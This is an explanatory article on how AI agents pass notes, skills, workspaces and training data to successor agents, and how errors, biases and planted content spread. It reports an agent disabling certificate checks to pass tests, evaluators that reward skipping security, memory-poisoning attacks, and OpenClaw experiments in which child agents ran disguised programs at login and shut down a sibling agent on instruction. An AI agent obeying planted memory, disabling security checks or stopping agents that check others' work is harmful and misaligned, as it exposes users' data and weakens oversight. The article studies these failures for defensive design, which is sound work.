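# Memory passed between generations of AI agents, and the errors and biases it carries

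## What one generation of agents passes to the next

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, so it can act over many steps. The model keeps nothing from one job to the next unless someone retrains it, so developers let an agent pass on notes, pieces of code, a whole conversation, or data for training the next model. Later agents also receive any mistakes in that material.

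Suppose a coding agent works on a program that connects only to a test server on the developer's own machine. The server's security certificate, the file that proves its identity, is home-made, so every connection fails. The agent turns off the certificate check, the tests pass, and it saves a note: "If a connection fails, turn off the certificate check." That advice is sound for this project. Weeks later, another agent reads the note while working on a shop's payment program. A connection fails there too, this time because the server cannot prove its identity. The agent turns off the check, and the program will now send card details to any server impersonating the payment company. The note accurately recorded what had worked, but it left out that the fix was safe only because the program connected to nothing but a local test server.

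The agent that wrote the note is the predecessor, and the agent that received it is the successor. One step from predecessor to successor is a generation, and a chain or tree of agents linked by such steps is a lineage. The note was in a memory store, which is text or code outside the model that later agents can read.

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, give a compact formula for an agent that changes from task to task:

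Π<sub>j+1</sub> = f(Π<sub>j</sub>, τ<sub>j</sub>, r<sub>j</sub>)

Here Π<sub>j</sub> is the agent system at step j, τ<sub>j</sub> is the record of what it did on the task, r<sub>j</sub> is the feedback it got, and f is the procedure that turns these three inputs into the next system. A fault can enter through any of the inputs or through f. In the certificate example, the record was accurate and the tests did pass, but a fault entered through f when the agent turned one event into a general rule.

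### The channels of inheritance

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's memory into memory inside the model, chiefly its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and memory outside it, such as text records and searchable indices. People can read most of the external memory, but they cannot read lessons from the weights in the same way. Material passes from one agent to the next through five main channels.

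| Channel | Who writes it | Who reads it | Can a person inspect it? | Can a person undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context copied at spawning | The parent agent, or software that copies its conversation | The child agent | Yes, if the software keeps a transcript | Partly: stopping the child discards its copy but leaves its finished work |
| Shared store of notes | Agents, and people who edit the files | Every later agent with access | Yes | Yes, by editing or deleting the entry |
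| Library of skills | Agents, developers and outside contributors | Any agent that loads the skill | Yes, though this may mean reading code | Yes, unless other code has come to depend on it |
| Inherited workspace | The predecessor, in the course of its work | The successor that gets the copy | Yes, though there may be a great deal of it | Yes, from an earlier version |
| Weights changed by training | A training procedure, from data that agents or people produce | Every agent that runs on the model | The data, yes; the weights, not by reading them | Only by going back to an earlier model |

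A running agent can create, or spawn, a new agent. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) models the result as a tree in which every agent except the root has exactly one parent, and it defines three modes of inheritance. A child may receive the parent's full memory, a subset chosen by the parent's selection rule, or none of it. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, offers both extremes. A child called a fork receives the parent's whole conversation. Other children start with an empty conversation, but they receive a task message written by the parent, the full text of any skill named in their definition, and usually the project's instruction files. Even a child without the parent's memory can therefore pick up the parent's mistake from the task message. Inherited memory is copied when the child is created, so the parent may later correct itself while the child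 goes on working from the old version. Cai and colleagues count this divergence between parent and child memories among the weaknesses of current systems.

With a shared store, the predecessor doesn't need to know who will read its notes. Claude Code keeps a directory of plain-text notes for each project, which the agent writes from the user's corrections and preferences. According to Anthropic, each new session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever limit comes first, and opens the detailed files only when it needs them. Because each project has its own directory, the certificate note would by default stay out of the payment program. It could still get there if the developer copied it into the user-level rules, which Claude Code loads in every project, or changed the settings so that several projects shared one directory. Claude Code deletes session transcripts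 after a set period but keeps the notes, so anyone checking an old note may find that the record of the events behind it is gone.

A skill is a reusable procedure or piece of code that an agent stores for later tasks. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, distinguish text notes, which influence the model's reasoning, from executable tools, which extend what the agent can do. This difference affects whether a successor notices an inherited mistake. A successor that reads "turn off the certificate check" has a chance to reject the advice, but if its predecessor stored a connection function with the check already off, the successor may run it without reading the code. Lin and colleagues also argue that tool libraries tend to grow and rarely shrink, because selection for success at tasks rarely favours giving up a capability.

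A whole workspace carries much more than a set of notes. *AgentGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) describes a system for data-science competitions in which each inheriting agent starts in a fresh workspace with a copy of one or more parents' code, recorded attempts, notes and version history, plus a generated summary. The agent decides which parts to open. The copy leaves out the folder that held the parent's own inheritance, so the archive goes back exactly one generation. Older choices can still survive in the code without the record that would explain them.

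Tan and colleagues compared agents that inherited a workspace with agents that started from nothing. Across 16 competitions, inheriting agents beat the solution they had to replace in 505 of 714 contests (70.7%), while agents starting from nothing did so in 8 of 45 (17.8%). This gap overstates the benefit of inheritance, since an agent that begins with a good solution needs only a small improvement to win. A separate control in which no agent inherited anything provides a more informative comparison. At the full budget, its solutions ranked above 67.25% of human teams on average, against 71.13% for the system with inheritance. The gain is modest, and Tan and colleagues do not claim to have isolated inheritance as its cause.

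Training changes a model's weights, which affects every agent that runs on the model, whatever its task. Lin and colleagues stress that developers can reverse changes to text but cannot precisely roll back changes to weights. A developer who has kept the earlier model can return to it, but loses everything useful that the model has learned since. Reading the training data also offers limited protection, because distillation (training one model on another's outputs) can pass on traits that no reader would notice in those outputs.

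### Three kinds of successor

The word "successor" covers agents in quite different positions. A spawned child works while its parent is still running, so the parent can answer questions or check the result. However, the two often run on the same model and so may overlook the same things. Claude Code allows three layers of child agents below the main conversation by default, so a message can pass through several agents within one job.

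A later session usually cannot ask an earlier one questions. It has only the notes, skills or files that remain, and the project may have changed since their author last saw it. The developer may also have switched to another model, which may read an ambiguous note differently.

A newly trained model inherits lessons through its weights. Because these lessons are not stored separately, the model cannot inspect a mistaken one and reject it the way an agent can ignore a file.

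Real systems mix these positions. *PrimeAgentOrchestrator* (2026) contrasts its design with an earlier one, AgentSpawn, in which a child receives selected code files, documentation and turns of conversation from the parent's current session. In the newer design, a child receives facts and conversation history from months of earlier sessions. It is still a spawned child, but much of what it inherits is the kind of memory a later session would get. Gao and colleagues make a related distinction between adaptation during a task and adaptation between tasks.

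Most experiments test only one kind of successor, so their results may not apply to other kinds. In the *AgentGA* contests, for example, fresh agents could open or ignore a predecessor's files, and the underlying model stayed the same. The contests don't measure what would happen if developers trained a new model on those files. A repair's effect also depends on the kind of successor. Deleting the certificate note protects sessions that have not yet started, but not a child that already holds a copy or a model whose training data included it.

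### Why the inheritance is Lamarckian

Lin and colleagues call the inheritance of agent memory Lamarckian because what an agent learns in its lifetime passes directly to its successors. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. In Darwin's account of natural selection, as biologists now understand it, inherited variations spread when they help their carriers reproduce, and what an animal learns does not enter its offspring's genes.

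*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the speed of these mechanisms in a mathematical model. Under Darwinian evolution, each lineage has a fixed behaviour, and the population improves only as the better-adapted lineages multiply. This can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is initially rare. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also improve their behaviour by learning and pass on the improvement, so the population doesn't have to wait for a rare lineage to take over. The paper adds agent-directed evolution, in which individuals generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them, keep the best and decide how widely to search. It traces the idea to a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin, who expected artificial organisms to evolve much faster than living ones for this reason. The model is consistent with that expectation when learning is effective enough,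 with agent-directed evolution the fastest and Darwinian evolution the slowest.

The same directness lets mistakes spread quickly. A harmful mutation has to get past natural selection before it can become common, but a hundred successors can read an agent's mistaken note the day it is written, before anyone has found out whether it works elsewhere. Agent lineages are seldom purely Lamarckian, however. *AgentGA* passes on acquired work but adds selection by making each newcomer compete with the solution it would replace. How well this protects the lineage depends on whether the competition measures the right thing.

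### Random error, systematic bias and planted content

A random error is a slip that could just as easily not have happened. If the certificate note had included the words "on the test server", one agent might have dropped them in a summary while another, given the same text, kept them. Separate copies tend to have errors in different places, so comparing several copies will often reveal them. A single chain has no separate copies to compare, and each successor builds on whatever version it received.

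Systematic bias pushes many copies in the same direction. Suppose the evaluator that scores agents' work rewards passing tests and ignores security. Agents in many separate lineages will then find that turning off the security check raises their scores. Their notes will agree, but that agreement isn't evidence that the notes are true. Lin and colleagues, citing work by Shao and colleagues, describe a slower form in which, as an agent accumulates memories of completed tasks, these can dilute or overwrite its memories about safety. This can happen without an attacker, even when each update looks reasonable by itself.

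More effort can make bias worse. In Lo and Zhao's model an action succeeds with probability p, and a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction f = p of its members chooses that action. Any other fraction costs it growth, by the amount

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

If the evaluator has the wrong target, agents that search among more variants reach that target sooner, and their measured performance improves while the true loss remains. For example, if p is 0.7 and the evaluator's target is 0.5, a lineage that settles on 0.5 loses about 0.08 in logarithmic growth each generation, or roughly 8% of its growth factor. In this model, competition over real outcomes can eventually correct the population, but perhaps slowly. The model has only two actions and two states of the environment, so it illustrates the mechanism but cannot be used to estimate a rate for real agents.

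Planted content is material that an outsider puts into a memory store to steer later agents, a practice called memory poisoning. An attacker might write the certificate note on purpose and present it as a tested solution. Lin and colleagues point out that the attacker need not return for each session, because later agents copy the entry forward with everything else. The attacker can also word the entry so that successors are more likely to keep and reuse it than they would a random error. A single planted entry may not visibly affect average performance, so provenance, the record of who or what wrote an entry, from which sources and when, is more useful than an overall score. The text alone may not reveal the cause, because carelessness, a bad evaluator and an attacker can all produce the same sentence about certificates.

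### How copying errors mount

Computers copy files almost perfectly. Loss sets in when a model rewrites the contents, for instance by summarising old notes to make room for new ones. If each such hand-over preserves a fact with probability q, the fact survives n hand-overs with probability

P(n) = q<sup>n</sup>.

With q = 0.98 and n = 50 this gives 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.36. A process that keeps 98% of its facts at each step loses half of them after about 34 steps and nearly two thirds after fifty. A small change in fidelity has a large effect on survival. The probability that a fact survives fifty hand-overs is 0.95 at q = 0.999 and 0.005 at q = 0.9.

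The calculation assumes that every hand-over carries the same risk, that errors are independent, and that nobody corrects them. Independence is doubtful when one model does all the rewriting. Suppose the model always drops the same 2% of facts, perhaps the awkward conditions attached to rules, and keeps the rest. Then 98% of the original facts remain after the first hand-over, and the same 98% remain after the fiftieth, because the model has already dropped everything it tends to drop. The total loss is far smaller than calculated, but it may consist of the conditions a successor needs in order to know when a rule applies.

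Correction changes the result just as much. If each hand-over also gives a lost fact a 10% chance of recovery, for example because the successor rereads the original code, the probability that the fact is present settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or about 0.83. Redundancy also helps against independent errors. If three agents copy each fact separately and the successor keeps what at least two of them preserved, a fact's chance of surviving fifty hand-overs rises from 0.36 to about 0.94. Such a vote doesn't protect against a bias that all three agents share, and it will preserve a planted entry that all three have copied.

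## Deciding how much a successor receives

A parent agent can give the child it spawns all of its memory, a selection, or none. Someone makes this choice at every hand-over, even if only by keeping the default setting. A child that gets too little will repeat work its parent has already done, while one that gets too much also receives the parent's errors, instructions meant for other jobs, and private data it doesn't need.

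### Full, partial and empty inheritance

Cai and colleagues attach a rule to their three modes of inheritance. Write m(a) for the memory that parent a can access, and m(b) for the memory that its child b can access. Then:

- under full inheritance, m(b) ⊆ m(a);
- under partial inheritance, m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b), where σ(a, b) ⊆ m(a);
- under no inheritance, m(b) ⊆ ∅.

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right, and ∅ is the empty set. The parent's selection rule, σ, depends on the child as well as the parent, so the same parent can give different subsets to a child that writes documentation and a child that repairs a database. An agent framework breaks the rule if a child can read anything outside its allowance, even if no harm follows.

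The rule limits what a child may read but doesn't help the parent choose σ. It also treats memory as separate items that the parent either passes on or holds back. In practice, parents also rewrite items, and a summary in the task message can lose or distort information that an unedited subset would have kept.

Full copying has a simple consequence. Suppose the root agent's memory contains a bad entry when it spawns a child. The child's memory equals the parent's, so the child has the entry too, and so does every agent that the child spawns in turn. If each agent creates four children and the tree has three layers below the root, one entry reaches 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 agents. Selection shrinks this number quickly. If each hand-over passes the entry on with probability s, the expected number of affected descendants is

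4s + 16s<sup>2</sup> + 64s<sup>3</sup>,

which is 14 for s = 0.5 and 3 for s = 0.25. The calculation assumes that each hand-over filters independently. When every parent applies the same selection rule to similar tasks, an entry that gets through once will tend to get through everywhere.

### What children inherit in OpenClaw

Cai and colleagues tested these ideas on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for personal agents. When an OpenClaw agent spawns a child, the software gives the child two instruction files and, as a fallback, the parent's stored login credentials. In practice, the child also receives the parent's chat history and tool settings.

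In one demonstration, the researchers told the main agent to read a certain file and report its contents whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". The main agent then spawned a child whose only job was to tell jokes about history. The researchers changed the file and sent the child a message containing the word, and the child read the file and reported the new contents. The child had therefore inherited the rule, even though the rule had nothing to do with its job. It cannot have been repeating something from the copied conversation, because the new contents did not exist when it began.

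A child's tools determine what it can do with an inherited instruction. By default, OpenClaw children could use every tool except four that manage sessions, and the researchers had enabled command-line access. When the researchers instructed it to, a child made a disguised program executable, ran it and set it to start at every login, and the framework did not intervene. In another test, a child that reported the price of Bitcoin shut down a sibling that was tracking the price, simply because it received a message with instructions to do so. A child could inherit instructions to do the same things, and the sibling it shuts down might be an agent whose job is to check the others' work.

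The researchers reproduced the weaknesses with models from five other vendors, which supports their view that the fault lies in the framework. Their demonstrations show that these failures can happen, but they did not measure how often an inherited instruction takes effect. Two other frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes, start each child from a prompt written for its role, so a bad entry reaches the child only if the parent includes it. Cai and colleagues point out that this limit is a convention that neither framework enforces, and that it could disappear as the frameworks add features.

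### Copies that go stale

A child copied at time t<sub>0</sub> keeps the certificate note even if the parent deletes its own copy five minutes later. The child also misses useful news, such as a security warning, that reaches the parent after t<sub>0</sub>. Children's discoveries do not automatically reach their parents or siblings either.

Even a single well-chosen item can go out of date, so passing on less does not solve this problem. Cai and colleagues propose a shared log that agents can add to but not delete from. When the parent withdraws an item, it logs the withdrawal and the time. Before acting on an inherited item, the child checks the log for a withdrawal of that item later than t<sub>0</sub> and ignores the item if it finds one.

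The log helps only if the parent notices the mistake, and it cannot undo what the child did before the withdrawal. The child may also have reworded the advice in its own plan, where a check on the original item will miss it. Cai and colleagues add that a model may not respond properly to a warning that its information is stale, and they suggest that the framework should refuse any action based on an outdated version. They argue for these defences but do not measure how well they work.

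### What inheritance adds to performance

Starting every agent with an empty memory would avoid all these problems. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much inheritance helps. One of the more direct comparisons comes from AgentGA, the system for data-science competitions. Tan and colleagues tested three arrangements with the same model and tools on 16 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where entrants build programs that make predictions from tables of data.

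| Arrangement | What a new agent starts with | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in one long conversation | Nothing | 61.20% |
| Repeated fresh starts, with the usual stopping rule | Nothing | 65.76% |
| Repeated fresh starts, for the full 20 rounds | Nothing | 67.25% |
| Repeated starts with inheritance | Usually a copy of one or more earlier workspaces | 71.13% |

The score is the percentage of human teams that a solution outranks, calculated as 100(1 − r/N) for rank r on a leaderboard of N teams. The researchers submitted solutions to Kaggle only after the runs had finished, so the agents could not tune their work to the leaderboard. When many teams have nearly equal results, a tiny improvement in prediction can move a solution past hundreds of them, so ranks can exaggerate small differences.

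Repeated fresh starts did better than a single agent partly because the single agent quit early. It was allowed 180 attempts, but in 14 of the 16 competitions it stopped well short, after a median of 22.5 scored experiments. Launching new agents, each with a short assignment, kept the search going, and a developer can get that benefit without passing on any memory.

The last step adds inheritance, and its benefit is the least certain. With the same stopping rule, the system scored an average of 5.37 points higher with inheritance than with fresh starts, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.80 to 12.29, so there may be no benefit. Inheritance did better in 11 competitions and worse in four, with one tie. Nearly half of the total gain came from a single competition, in which the system scored 92.17% with inheritance and 49.23% without. Excluding that competition, the average gain falls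 to about 2.9 points. Tan and colleagues found a statistically significant rise across all three arrangements, but that test did not isolate the effect of inheritance.

Fresh starts at full budget ran 4,007 scored experiments and the inheriting system ran 3,286, so the inheriting system's better results did not come from trying more solutions. Its agents did use the language model more, at a total cost of about $155, compared with $74 for the fresh starts. Sixteen competitions with one model are too few to estimate the size of any benefit precisely.

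All agents that inherited a workspace consulted the parent's summary and its record of attempts, and 91.8% opened some of its code, but only 40.7% looked at the version history. As the search went on, the typical archive grew from 105 to 308 text files, yet the number of times agents consulted it hardly changed. A successor can therefore inherit a large archive but use little of it, so that much of what it learns depends on the summary. By contrast, when a long conversation is copied into the successor's context, the model has to process all of it.

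AgentGA also tells each child agent to rerun its parent's best configuration before trying anything new. This catches results that the child cannot reproduce, but not a bad measure of success. In one competition, the real test data came from a later period than the training data, while AgentGA's internal test used randomly chosen rows from the training period. Over generations, the lineage improved by 10% on the internal test while its leaderboard score fell from 31.5% to 26.0%. Tan and colleagues suspect that the mismatch in dates caused this, but they did not establish it.

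### What agents choose to hand down

In AgentGA, people designed the archive that children receive. Some newer systems leave more of this design to the agents. *HYPERAGENTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that contain both the code for doing a task and the code for rewriting the program. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, the parent produces a modified version of itself, and the system tests the new version and adds it to the archive. The underlying language model stays the same.

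The starting program was very simple, and the half that did the rewriting received the location of the code, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left. During runs on judging research papers and training simulated robots, later programs added a tracker that recorded each generation's scores and calculated whether they were rising. They also added a persistent memory for scores, explanations and plans. According to one entry, generation 55 was the most accurate at judging papers, at 63%, but rejected too many of them, while generation 64 had 61% accuracy and a better balance. The entry included a recommendation to combine the two. A later entry described an attempted correction that had gone too far, with generation 66 accepting 94% of papers and its accuracy falling to 52%.

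Such notes let a successor avoid repeating a failed change, but they also turn weak evidence into firm statements. If the percentages came from the training set of 100 papers, generations 55 and 64 differed by only two papers, which could easily be chance. The entry called generation 55 the most accurate without giving the number of papers or any margin of error. A successor would need the raw results to see how weak the evidence for the ranking was.

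Zhang and colleagues then moved evolved programs to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the rewriting code and ran 50 rounds from each starting point. Median accuracy was 0.0 when starting from the original program and 0.630 when starting from the evolved programs. Transferring only the evolved rewriting code gave 0.620, while transferring only the task code improved accuracy by just 0.100. Most of the benefit therefore came from inheriting a way to make improvements, and the solutions to the old tasks helped little.

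The original program scored zero because it failed to give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. When the researchers allowed the rewriting code to change and ran 200 rounds, the evolved programs reached 0.640 and the original program 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is consistent with inheritance giving a head start that a fresh lineage can largely make up with enough time. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the transfer to the memory and the tracker, but they base this on reading the programs and did not test it by removing those features.

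Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, studied one long-running main agent that spawns workers, each of which writes one candidate program. A worker starts with a copy of a parent program and whatever background the main agent chooses to supply. The main agent can rewrite its search rules, tools and memory between batches of work, and it revised its memory in all 21 runs.

In 14 of the runs, the agent began giving workers material from a second program, the donor, alongside the parent. The amount varied widely:

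- On a task about drawing a simplified map, workers got the donor's complete code. This preserved everything but tempted them to overwrite good parts of the parent, so the agent changed its instructions to require a comparison part by part, keeping the parent's version in cases of doubt.
- On a task about planning a cleaning route, workers got only what the donor had added to its own parent. The first two attempts improved on their parents by 1.28% and 0.48%, and a later one ended a run of 20 attempts without progress.
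- On a task about stacking boxes, workers at first got written reports of other designs. After two attempts with no benefit, the agent switched to full code.
- On a task about skating around blocks, workers got a structured list of measured gains. The agent adopted it after a worker reported that the shared notes wrongly credited the leading lineage with gains it did not have.

In the last case, the inherited notes were wrong about provenance. A worker that believed the notes would have had no reason to add the missing improvements, because it would have thought they were already there.

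Passing on code was not always enough either. On a task about packing 26 circles into a square, the parent programs searched under a time limit, so running the same code again did not always reproduce the best arrangement. The agent began saving the arrangement as numbers, checking it and giving it to workers. This ended a run of 17 attempts that had made almost no progress.

Stale copies also led to duplicate work. When eight workers started at the same time on the cleaning-route task, none could see the others' results, and four of them made the same change. The agent then ran at most three workers at once and wrote each worker's instructions only when that worker was about to start. Ahmed and colleagues analysed one run per task, and many changes built on one another, so they could explain the agent's choices but not measure how much each one helped.

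### Selecting by relevance

Organon's agent worked out what to pass on by trial and error. A parent that spawns a child in the middle of a job has no time for that and needs a rule it can apply at once. Costa (2026), in *AgentSpawn*, proposes one for coding agents. The parent gives each item in its memory a relevance score:

r = 0.3K + 0.3D + 0.2T + 0.2S

K is the share of the task's keywords that appear in the item. D measures how closely the item is tied to the files and functions the task involves. T is recency, which decays exponentially with the item's age. S is the similarity in meaning between the item and the task, measured by comparing a language model's numerical representations of the two. The child receives every item with a score above 0.5. The parent chooses skills separately, by their similarity to the task, and can then tailor them, for example by changing a general instruction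 to write thorough tests into an instruction to test one particular function with a particular testing tool.

Costa reports higher completion rates and lower memory use for the design, but lists building a prototype and testing it on benchmarks as future work. Those figures are therefore not evidence that the design works.

The formula's weak point is that relevance is a poor guide to truth or safety. In an invented example, a child must test a payment program's connection, and the certificate note scores K = 0.5, D = 0.8, T = 0.9 and S = 0.7. Its relevance is 0.15 + 0.24 + 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.71, so the child receives it. An older item that limits the advice to the local test server scores K = 0.25, D = 0.5, T = 0.1 and S = 0.5. Its relevance is 0.345, so the parent leaves it out. Any rule that scores items one at a time can separate advice from the condition that makes it safe, and a preference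 for recent items makes this more likely when the condition is older. Storing the advice and its condition as one item would prevent this.

### One user's data in another user's agent

Relevant information can still be private. A customer's complaint may be highly relevant to a bug and still be something the child should not see. Copying everything to the child makes the problem worse. For example, a personal assistant that knows its owner's emails and medical appointments might spawn a child to answer questions in a sports club's group chat. If the child receives the whole conversation, it holds the owner's private details while taking messages from other people. Even without an attack, it might try to be helpful and mention a hospital appointment when someone asks whether the owner can play on Tuesday.

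Inherited credentials expose more data, since they can open accounts whose contents were never in the parent's memory. Copies also make deletion harder. If a customer asks a company to erase their data, removing it from the parent leaves it in every child's conversation and in every workspace that a successor has copied. Cai and colleagues showed that OpenClaw children receive chat history and authentication profiles, which makes a leak between users plausible, but they did not test whether one user's data reached another.

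Cai and colleagues propose dividing the parent's memory into segments and labeling each one, for example as public, local to a task or privileged. A child then receives only the segments that its role allows. The method depends on accurate labels, and they leave how to assign them to future work. A company with many customers would also need to record whose data each segment contains. Two customers' orders may be equally sensitive, but an agent that serves one customer should not see the other's.

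### A parent that spawns a test-writing child

Suppose a coding agent has spent three hours adding refunds to a shop's payment program and then spawns a child agent to write tests for the refund function. It would be better for the parent to pass on a selection of its memory than all or none of it. Copying everything would be easy, but the parent's memory contains much that could harm the tests or leak. If the child received nothing, it would have to rediscover the shop's rules.

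| Item in the parent's memory | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's written rules for refunds | Pass on in full | The tests should check the program against these rules |
| The function's name, inputs and outputs, and the version of the code | Pass on | The child needs them to call the function and to notice later changes |
| The project's testing conventions and one good example | Pass on | They save time and carry little risk |
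| A record that the simulated payment server fails if two tests use it at once | Pass on, with the error message | The child avoids a known failure and can check the claim |
| The certificate note | Rewrite with its condition | It is true of the local test server and dangerous elsewhere |
| The parent's explanation of why its code is correct | Withhold at first | It could lead the child to repeat the parent's mistake |
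| The customer complaint that prompted the work | Replace with invented data | The tests need the pattern of payments, not the person |
| Login details for the live payment service | Withhold | Tests should never move real money |

Withholding the parent's explanation protects the child's independence. Suppose the rules state that total refunds may not exceed the original payment, but the parent's code checks each refund against that payment separately. After reading the parent's explanation, the child may test one refund of £120 on a payment of £100, see the program reject it and report success. It is more likely to try two refunds of £60, which the program would wrongly allow, if it works from the rules instead. Once the child has written its first tests, the parent can share the explanation so that the child can look for gaps.

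The certificate note needs the most careful wording. The parent could write, "The test server on this machine has a self-signed certificate. Set the tests to trust that one certificate, and do not change the check in the payment program." This wording keeps the useful fact, states where it applies, and removes the need to turn off the check.

The parent should limit the child's tools to those its task requires. The child needs to read the code, write to the test folder and run the tests, but it doesn't need to edit the payment program or contact the real payment company. If the developer changes the refund rules while the child is working, the parent should send the new rules or stop the child and start again. Before handing in its tests, the child should compare the rules it received with the current ones.

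The parent also has to decide what to accept back from a child. In Costa's design, a parent can add a child's successful skills to its own library, and one possible measure of success is the share of tests passed. That measure would mislead here, because a child can reach 100% by writing tests that no program could fail. The parent should instead put a known mistake into a copy of the refund function, such as allowing refunds larger than the payment, and keep the child's method only if the child's tests catch the mistake.

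## Condensing experience into notes that can be handed on

Three hours of coding produce an episode, the raw record of every command, file and error message, rather than the tidy list of facts and rules that the parent in the payment example could choose from. To give a successor something shorter, a model has to write a lesson, a general note drawn from one or more episodes. When new episodes arrive, the model may also rewrite its existing lessons. Researchers call this consolidation, and it can make a memory worse even when every episode behind it was a success.

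### From episode to lesson

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, printed the full text of one such step. Their agent was solving puzzles modelled on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. In each puzzle the agent sees examples of one grid of coloured cells turning into another, and must write a program that applies the same rule. The step went as follows:

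1. The agent wrote a program that kept only the shapes inside a large rectangular frame, and the program passed all ten examples.
2. The software placed the record of this attempt beside two older ones. The model could leave the records alone, delete some, or extract a lesson. It saw that the new record and one of the older ones both involved a frame, and chose to extract a lesson from these two.
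3. The model received the two records and the existing lessons, and wrote a replacement for the whole list. Each lesson had one part on when to use it and another on what to do.
4. The software installed the new list and removed the two records from the agent's history.

The new list held two lessons about frames and omitted the old list's only lesson, which was about puzzles that join two grids side by side. This omission erased the old lesson, because under the prompt's rules any lesson the model did not mention was deleted. The records behind the new lessons were also gone from the agent's history, so a successor could not check the lessons there.

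A lesson can also be wrong from the start. In another run, the researchers showed the model its failed attempts as well as its successes, expecting this to help it discard bad lessons. Two of its five final lessons described a rule for tidying up letter-like shapes that no puzzle contained. The researchers traced the rule to a line of code that recurred in the failed programs.

### Four ways to store the same experience

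Developers can keep the episodes, condense them all at once, rewrite one document again and again, or add separate notes to a list.

| Method | What a successor reads | Case for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw episodes | The records themselves, or some of them | Keeps details that nobody knew would matter | Grows with every task |
| One-pass summary | Lessons written from the whole collection at once | The model can compare all the evidence and never edits its own summaries | Someone must repeat the work when new episodes arrive |
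| Continual rewriting | The latest version of a document | Stays short and takes in new experience at once | One bad rewrite can destroy everything before it |
| Itemised additions | A list of separate notes | A mistake in one note leaves the others intact | Duplicates and outdated notes pile up |

Agent Workflow Memory, a method from 2024, turns successful episodes into templates, each with a reason and a series of actions. A template for a shopping agent might list these steps: search, open a product, choose the size and buy. The template leaves the particular product blank, so one purchase can guide many others. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that an agent with this kind of memory scored 0.64 when the memory drew on 8 examples and 0.20 when it drew on 128, the same score as an agent without memory. In one run the memory grew from eight templates to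 sixteen, and the new ones mostly repeated the old ones for particular kinds of product.

Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps one document of strategies and examples, which a model rewrites after every task. It needs no answer key, so an agent can use it on new work. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a case where such a document held 18,282 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) after 60 steps, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the document to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no memory. They call this context collapse, and they use the term brevity bias for a slower drift towards short, generic advice. One of their examples, from earlier work on generating software tests, is "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", from which a child agent writing tests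 would learn nothing about refunds.

Agentic Context Engineering divides the work of turning experience into notes among three roles. A generator attempts the task and marks which existing notes helped or misled it. A reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and a curator turns these into a few short entries, each with an identifier and separate counts of how often it helped and did harm. Ordinary code then merges the entries into the list, so no single call to a model can replace the whole memory. The paper reports an average gain of 10.6% over strong alternatives on agent tasks.

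Separate entries protect against sudden collapse but don't stop a slower decline. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran the method for 400 steps on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, its final score was 50 points below its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points below with Claude Sonnet 5. They also tested six other published methods, and each of the seven fell from its peak in at least one setting.

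Keeping the episodes often worked better than condensing them. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, GPT-5.4-mini completed 51.6% of tasks without memory and 91.1% when it could read all the episodes. With the same experience condensed, it completed 75.3% under Agentic Context Engineering, 69.1% under Agent Workflow Memory and 57.1% under Dynamic Cheatsheet. These are averages over four repeats. However, each episode was already a summary of one attempt, so the result is better evidence against merging episodes than against shortening them. Results on AppWorld were mixed. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Agentic Context Engineering scored 74%, while no selection of episodes scored above 70%.

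### A memory built from correct answers

A memory can fail because the experience behind it was poor. To rule this out, Zhang, Lin and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, gave it the correct solution to each and had it write lessons from the solutions. They then tested it on the same puzzles. In one version the model condensed all the solutions in a single pass. In the other it updated its memory after each puzzle and went through the set repeatedly. Both versions used the same model and instructions.

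By round 10, continual rewriting had brought accuracy down to 52.6%, or 10 of the 19 puzzles. The one-pass memory stayed at the ceiling, or within one puzzle of it. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of failures, but in the results it is roughly the share of successes.)

When the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, the contrast was smaller. The one-pass memory averaged 70.0% and the continually rewritten one 55.8%. The researchers also widened the test to 33 puzzles, choosing those that GPT-5.4 solved without memory in at least half of ten runs.

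| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After round 1 of consolidation | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After round 10 | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The first row suggests that the perfect score on the original 19 puzzles was partly luck. If GPT-5.4 could solve those 19 every time, and the other 14 at least half the time, its average without memory would be at least 79%. Some of the fall from 100% would therefore have happened without memory. The loss of 20 points on the wider set is a better estimate of memory's effect, although choosing puzzles by their results in the same ten runs slightly inflates the no-memory score.

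The results in the last column are harder to attribute to luck. If the model had an even chance of solving a puzzle, it would fail all ten attempts about one time in a thousand, but after one round of consolidation it failed all ten on 11 of the 33 puzzles. The lessons had made it unable to solve those puzzles but more reliable on the other 22, which it now solved about 83% of the time, so average accuracy hardly changed.

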